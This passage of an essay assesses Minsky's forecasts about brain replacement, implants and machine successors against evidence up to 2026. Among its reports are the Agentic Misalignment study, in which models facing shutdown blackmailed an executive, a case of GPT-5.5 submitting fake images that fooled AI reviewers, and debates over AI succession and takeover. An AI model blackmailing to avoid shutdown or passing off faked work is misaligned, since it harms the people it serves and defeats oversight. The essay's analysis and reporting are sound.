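For the tissue they cover, these maps meet most of his first requirement. They contribute much less to the second, because photographs of dead tissue do not show how a living synapse responds to a hormone.

Simulations offer a way to test whether that matters:

| Simulation | Size | Where the wiring came from | What it reproduced |
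|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | More than 125,000 nerve cells, about 50 million synapses | A connectome | Which cells respond to sugar and water, and which trigger feeding |
| Fruit fly visual system, 2024 | 64 types of cell | A connectome, with unknown values tuned by training on a motion-detection task | Cell activity reported in 26 earlier studies |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million nerve cells, 26 billion synapses | Biological databases | Electrical activity in detailed model cells, but no behaviour |
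| Human-scale brain, 2024 | 86 billion nerve cells, 47.8 trillion synapses | Estimates from brain scans | Patterns in scans of a resting brain, and responses in a visual task |

The fly simulations are good evidence for Minsky. The whole-brain model treats every nerve cell as the same simple device that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. It ignores the cells' shapes and almost all their chemistry, yet it correctly identified cells that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The human-scale simulation is weaker evidence because nobody has mapped a human brain's synapses. Its builders had to estimate the connections, and many different sets of connections could produce similar scans.

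The best evidence against Minsky comes from a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has 302 nerve cells, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. In 2023 a team at Princeton University stimulated the worm's nerve cells one at a time and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because nerve cells also influence each other by releasing chemicals that travel outside the synapses. These chemicals are part of the chemical environment in Minsky's second requirement, and the results suggest that a copy could not safely leave them out.

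His argument also proves less than he wanted. A working brain must tolerate the random variation it meets every day, such as a few dead cells or a change in temperature, but that doesn't mean it would tolerate losing a whole kind of signal. A copy might also behave like a normal brain while losing what made it a particular person's. The fly models reproduce things that nearly every fly does, and none of the four simulations recovered anything an individual had learned. Minsky needed a copy that kept one person's knowledge, which is a much harder test.

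His forecast that people will "entirely replace" their brains is **open**. His claim that a copy of a brain can omit most detail has partial support, but nobody yet knows which details a person could do without.

### Millions of electrodes

Minsky expected people to extend their brains before replacing them entirely, "perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes" in the corpus callosum. Implants in human trials have far fewer. The BrainGate trial began in 2004 with an array of about 100 electrodes. Neuralink's implant, which a person first received in January 2024, has 1,024. Later that year, surgeons briefly laid 4,096 of Precision Neuroscience's electrodes on the surface of one patient's brain.

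A million electrodes would therefore be about a thousand times as many as Neuralink's device carries. The number in long-term implants rose roughly tenfold in twenty years, and at that pace a further thousandfold increase would take until the 2080s. Growth could be faster. In 2025 a group led by Columbia University described a thin chip with 65,536 electrodes, tested in pigs and monkeys.

These implants also serve a different purpose from the one Minsky had in mind. They mostly pick up signals from areas that control movement or speech, so that paralysed people can move a cursor or talk through a computer. In one trial at the University of California, Davis, 256 electrodes were enough to turn a man's attempted speech into text with about 97% accuracy, restoring an ability he had lost to illness. Minsky wanted to add capacity that no brain has ever had, and that forecast is **open**.

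### Whether the result is the same person

Minsky ruled out brain transplants because the patient would lose their knowledge and mental processes. This reasoning implies that a person continues as long as their knowledge and processes do, whatever they are made of.

On that view, gradual replacement escapes the objection if each new part does the old part's job before the old one is removed. Minsky's fetal-cell grafts are a harder case because the new cells have learned nothing. One graft in a healthy brain might do little damage, since the surrounding tissue could retrain it. But if surgeons replaced every region this way and the retraining was poor, the patient would have undergone, in stages, the transplant that Minsky rejected.

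The objection doesn't apply to copying either, since a perfect copy loses no knowledge. In his 1992 talk *Virtual Molecular Reality*, Minsky looked forward to a time when it would be routine to "run nanoprobes into the brain", download its knowledge and load it into a better brain. He recommended freezing people until then.

However, copying has its own problem if the original brain survives the scan, because two people then wake up with the same memories. They cannot both be the one person who went in. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this difficulty in the 1950s, and Minsky's test of lost knowledge cannot settle it, because neither person has lost any. Destroying the original would leave only one candidate, but it seems odd that whether the copy is you should depend on what happens to somebody else.

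Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* argued that people should care about whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to them, rather than about identity, and a copy would have those connections. Minsky could accept this and keep his whole programme, but philosophers who think that a person is a living animal could not. In their view, a person dies when their last biological part is gone, however smooth the replacement and however well the machine preserves their memories.

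Gradual replacement avoids creating two people who both claim to be the original, unless someone saves the discarded parts and reassembles them. It is therefore the safer choice for anyone who doubts that a copy would be them. Minsky's claim that the person would survive is **unscorable**, because both a person who had survived and a perfect impostor would say that the procedure had worked.

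## Machine intelligence and the claim that robots will inherit the earth

Building a new mind from scratch avoids the question of whether a patient would survive having their brain replaced. Engineers have also made much more progress on new minds than on replacing existing brains. By December 2026, they had machines that could do many of the things Minsky described, running on conventional chips and without the need for a molecular assembler or a copied brain.

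### One way of thinking or many

Minsky blamed the failures of 1994's programs on each program's use of only one way to represent knowledge, such as if-then rules, sentences of logic, or "frames", which are like forms with blanks to fill in.

He had reached this view while building robots. In the 1960s he and Seymour Papert tried to make a machine with eyes and hands, as Minsky (1996) recalled in *Smart Machines*. One researcher tried to find the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden and others were only decoration. Another tried to identify surfaces by texture and shading, but this was no more reliable. The team decided that the robot needed several methods. Combining them "seemed almost immoral" to programmers who had learned to choose one good method and remove its bugs. In 1996, Minsky still thought it "almost impossible to get any two different AI programs to cooperate".

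His remedy was to give a machine a society of specialised processes, or agencies, like those in the brain. Some would record which methods had failed and block their use. In a 2010 interview, NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said the machine would need 20 or 30 ways of solving different kinds of problem and a "higher administrative device" to choose among them.

Engineers took a quite different approach. A modern language model is one large network containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and software adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Later stages reward useful answers and correct solutions. Nobody designs the agencies, and the approach is close to what Minsky complained about in the same interview, the belief in "one magic way to get a machine to be smart".

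Minsky underestimated how far neural networks would go. In an interview with Discover about his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, he said that "a neural network can't do logical reasoning". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model, which is a neural network, took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or rewrite it so that a computer can check every step.

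Minsky's diagnosis of what machines lacked has held up better than his proposed remedy. Systems that formalise proofs pair a neural network with a proof checker, a program that rejects any step that breaks strict rules of logic. The network can then try something else. Today's models can also treat a problem as prose, a picture or computer code, so they do not depend on one representation. But they acquired this flexibility from training, and machine intelligence turned out not to need anyone to discover first how the brain's societies of processes work. Minsky's forecast that people would make that discovery and put the result into computers is **open**.

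Minsky expected that a machine able to change its approach when stuck would convince any observer that it was conscious. AI systems now do this routinely, but people still disagree about whether any of them are conscious.

### Teams of agents

Some of today's systems look more like Minsky's proposal. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. For tests in mid-2026, its developers added a second AI agent to act as a demanding customer. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the second agent opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends faulty work back. This repeats until the agent accepts the work or the money runs out.

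This resembles Minsky's higher-level processes, which monitor lower ones and detect their mistakes. The parts are less similar. Minsky's agencies were simple and unlike one another, and intelligence came from how they worked together. In most AI teams, each member is already a capable general system, and the members are often copies of one network with different instructions, which makes them likely to share blind spots.

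The index's developers ran into a related problem when they tried to replace the human reviewers with AI. The automated reviewers gave the model GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score it deserved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could tell they were fake. The AI reviewers lacked the skills needed to do the work, and judging it required the same skills.

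A design called "mixture of experts" resembles Minsky's ideas mostly in name. It divides a network into parts, called experts, and uses only some of them for each fragment of text. In 2024 the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model and found no obvious pattern of experts specialising by topic.

### The *Life* list as a test

The machine described in *Life* would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The list is a good test of general ability, whoever wrote it, because it mixes book learning, manual work and social skill.

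Reading was a serious obstacle in 1970. Darrach reported that Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, "she didn't have it for lunch". Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 1,500 pages, at once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Shakespeare's complete works are slightly too long for that, at roughly 1.2 million tokens, but any single play fits easily. Current models can explain the plots, the puns and the old words, so AI passes this item.

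ChatGPT also does well at writing jokes. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz (2024) asked people and an early version of ChatGPT to write jokes to the same prompts. Raters found ChatGPT funnier than 63% to 87% of the people, depending on the task, though the people were not comedians. It is harder to say whether a machine could find a joke funny. When NOVA asked Minsky if a computer would ever laugh at *Seinfeld*, he said some graduate student would probably program one "that only laughs at Seinfeld".

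The evidence on office politics is partial. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), tested AI models in a setting closer to an office. Each model controlled email at a fictional company, and the messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials. However, the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and making a single threat is much simpler than keeping allies for years. Ordinary office work is also still difficult for AI models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI,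 and none met its standard for an employee.

To grease a car, a machine must find small, often awkwardly placed fittings and use a tool on them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested comparable skills by giving language models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts, keeping only its notes and code from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

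Results on real robots are also mixed but improving very quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from several benchmarks, finds that robot abilities improved more than ninefold in three months, after improving 2.4-fold in the previous year, but that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

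A specialised robot could probably learn to grease one type of car sooner. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says that an operator steers a robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. Robots learned to spread peanut butter and insert a key from video alone, although he had expected both tasks to require a sense of force. But the machine in *Life* was supposed to do everything on the list, and general-purpose systems are not yet reliable enough at manual work to do this task.

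Unitree G1 humanoids, the type in the simulated tests, boxed one another at a televised tournament in Hangzhou in May 2025. They punched, kicked and got up after falls, but human operators chose their moves.

AI in December 2026 therefore clearly passes two of the five items and has made some progress on the others. It also acquired its abilities in an unexpected order. The machine described in *Life* was supposed to reach average human ability first and genius a few months later. But Anthropic reports that its latest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, although no model could load the laundry at the time.

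Moravec (1994) explained this well in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. Evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that people do it badly but never noticed because they had no competition. He also expected general-purpose robots to enter factories, offices and some homes between 2000 and 2010, but they did not. He predicted robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040, which is still to come.

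### Thinking a million times faster

Minsky expected that engineers could design mind-children "to think a million times faster than we do". At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 32 seconds, and 114 years of it would take an hour, so he was correct to compare a year to "half a minute" and "an entire human lifetime" to an hour.

Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens a second at its highest effort setting. That is about 77 English words a second, some 30 times as fast as a person speaks. Reaching Minsky's millionfold advantage would require another factor of about 30,000, and Anthropic's optional fast mode makes the model at most 2.5 times as fast. The model also thinks for nearly four minutes before it starts to answer, which at Minsky's millionfold speed would equal about seven years of human thought.

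Minsky was right that events in chips happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells. But a brain has billions of cells working at once, while a computer running a language model may need billions or trillions of calculations to produce one token. Those calculations use up much of the chip's speed advantage. The delay is a nuisance in robotics, where *Robot-Use Agents* lists "the slowness of their thinking" among the limits of language models.

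Whole projects can go much faster than these figures suggest. In 2024 a team at Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalise much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Five years is about 1,500 times as long as Anthropic's 30 hours, but the comparison is loose because the AI could build on existing formal mathematics and many agents can divide up such work. Running a million copies would produce a million times as much thought, but not a single mind that lives a year in half a minute. Minsky said that engineers "could" build such a mind once they knew how, so the forecast is **open**.

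### "They will be our children"

Minsky's refusal to separate "us" from "them" depends on gradual replacement. If each person survives it, there is no moment when humans give way to something else. The machines that inherit the earth will then be people or their descendants, so humanity will have lost nothing.

Minsky's argument from continuity works only for people who have their brains replaced, and only if they survive it. A language model has never been a person. For minds that engineers build from scratch, his only remaining argument is that humans made them, but humans make many things that are not their children. Since engineers have built new minds without replacing anyone's brain, his argument for dropping "us" and "them" does not cover any machine that exists in 2026.

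Calling a machine a child also suggests that it will share its parents' values. Human children usually share some of them, though often fewer than their parents hoped, because they have similar brains and spend years depending on people who teach them. A machine need not have a humanlike brain or childhood. Minsky did not think parentage settled the matter, since he asked what mind-children should know and "who should decide their attributes".

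Moravec, who gave Minsky the term, did not rely on parentage either. In a May 1994 paper he wrote that humanity might produce a "worthy successor", but he proposed to keep superhuman machines in "disenfranchised bondage". Engineers would build the motivation to obey laws into robot-run companies, and other companies would police any that went wrong. Only humans could vote, and they would tax the companies to pay for their own comfortable retirement. Anyone who wanted to become a powerful machine would have to give up the legal status of a human and leave Earth, so biological humans would keep the planet while robots inherited the rest of the solar system.

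Language models offer a better case for the family resemblance than either man made in 1994. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including its stories, arguments and moral rules. In that sense they inherit human culture, and perhaps more of it than any one child does. Training on what earlier generations wrote is a fair example of "the inheritance of acquired characteristics", which Minsky mentioned in his essay.

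This gives a model knowledge of human values but does not ensure that it acts on them. Human writing also describes cruelty and fraud, so a model can learn from it both what the moral rules are and how to break them. Later training can also reward behaviour that no parent would want. In the blackmail experiment, models sometimes stated in their written reasoning that the threat was unethical and made it anyway. Learning from human culture makes a machine more likely to share human values, but does not guarantee that it will.

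### Minsky's warnings

If Darrach's unreliable article is accurate, Minsky had worried about this for decades. Darrach quotes him in 1970 as saying that once computers got control, "we might never get it back", and that with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets". Minsky feared that computers would design ever more intelligent computers, and he told Darrach that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon. Yet he replied "And why not?" when Darrach asked whether circuits might replace living things as the next stage of evolution.

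In 1987 Minsky gave Stewart Brand a more specific reason for concern, which was that machine evolution would be so fast that there would be "no time to iron out the bugs". As Ireson-Paine quotes him, a machine "might fill up the universe with styrofoam" because it had decided that the cosmos needed a shock absorber. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar danger famous with the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Such a machine could do this without any hostility to people, and having human makers would not stop it.

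By 1993 Minsky was impatient with people who disliked the idea of machine successors. When Horgan objected that science done by machines would not be human science, Minsky answered, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. Minsky said that people were "dressed up chimpanzees" and should dedicate themselves to creating beings smarter than themselves. The accusation fits someone who rejects a machine only because of what it is made of, but not someone who worries about the styrofoam.

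The 1994 essay contains one clear warning, that people "must always take care to maintain control" over anything able to reproduce itself. Minsky added "such as ourselves" in brackets, so he did not mean only machines. He did not explain how to maintain that control. In 2010 he told NOVA that the main priority should be "making one of us or replacing us with something intelligent enough" to escape the end of the universe. He seems to have thought both that a better mind would be worth having and that a faulty one could be a disaster, but he wrote very little in the essay about how to get one without the other.

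### The dispute over succession

People who want AI to succeed humanity now make the case more directly. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can stop researchers from figuring out how intelligence works. Researchers will go beyond the human level, he said, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He acknowledged that the successors might be augmented humans. Like Minsky, he thought people could choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them.

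Even if succession is inevitable, as Sutton argues, it may still be bad. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella tries to say when it would be good. In June 2025 he held a symposium in San Francisco on the "worthy successor", his term for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer it to decide the future. It would have to be conscious and able to keep discovering new kinds of value. If such a mind could have much richer experiences than any human, he sees no good reason for humans to keep control of the future forever. He does not think every powerful AI would qualify, and he wants governments to cooperate on controlling AI development.

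Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to build a successor worth having. Developers train AI systems without designing their goals, so a superhuman machine would probably pursue strange goals that nobody intended. It would use the world's resources to achieve them and kill everyone in the process. On this view, Minsky's styrofoam is the expected result, and calling the machine our child doesn't make that result any better.

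Other opponents object to how the choice is being made. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Public support matters even if the successors would be admirable, because without it a few companies would be deciding the future of people who had never agreed to it. The ban also directly challenges the first step of Sutton's argument, since it would work only if governments could act together.

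The opponents of succession have the stronger case for now. Its defenders have to show that a particular machine would have good values and a mind that matters morally, and nobody has a reliable test for either. That is a reason not to hand over the future today, but it doesn't prove that no machine could ever deserve it.

### Delegation and inheritance

In 2026, people are delegating work to machines. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on 41.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system in October 2025. A client who pays for this work can reject it, and the company that runs the model can withdraw the model. Even if machines did most of the work, they would not inherit the earth unless they held power that people could no longer take back.

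People could lose control to machines by delegating decisions to them, even if no machine seized control. Darrach's article described governments and companies handing computers one decision after another until they could not manage without them. It quoted Minsky as saying that switching off a system that runs a country's economy "is like cutting off its food supply". A society could still have the legal right to switch off its machines long after it had become unable to do so in practice.

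That has not happened to humanity as a whole, and Minsky set no date, so his forecast that robots will inherit the earth is **open**. His claim that they will be our children is **unscorable**, because he never said what would make a machine a child rather than just something people built.
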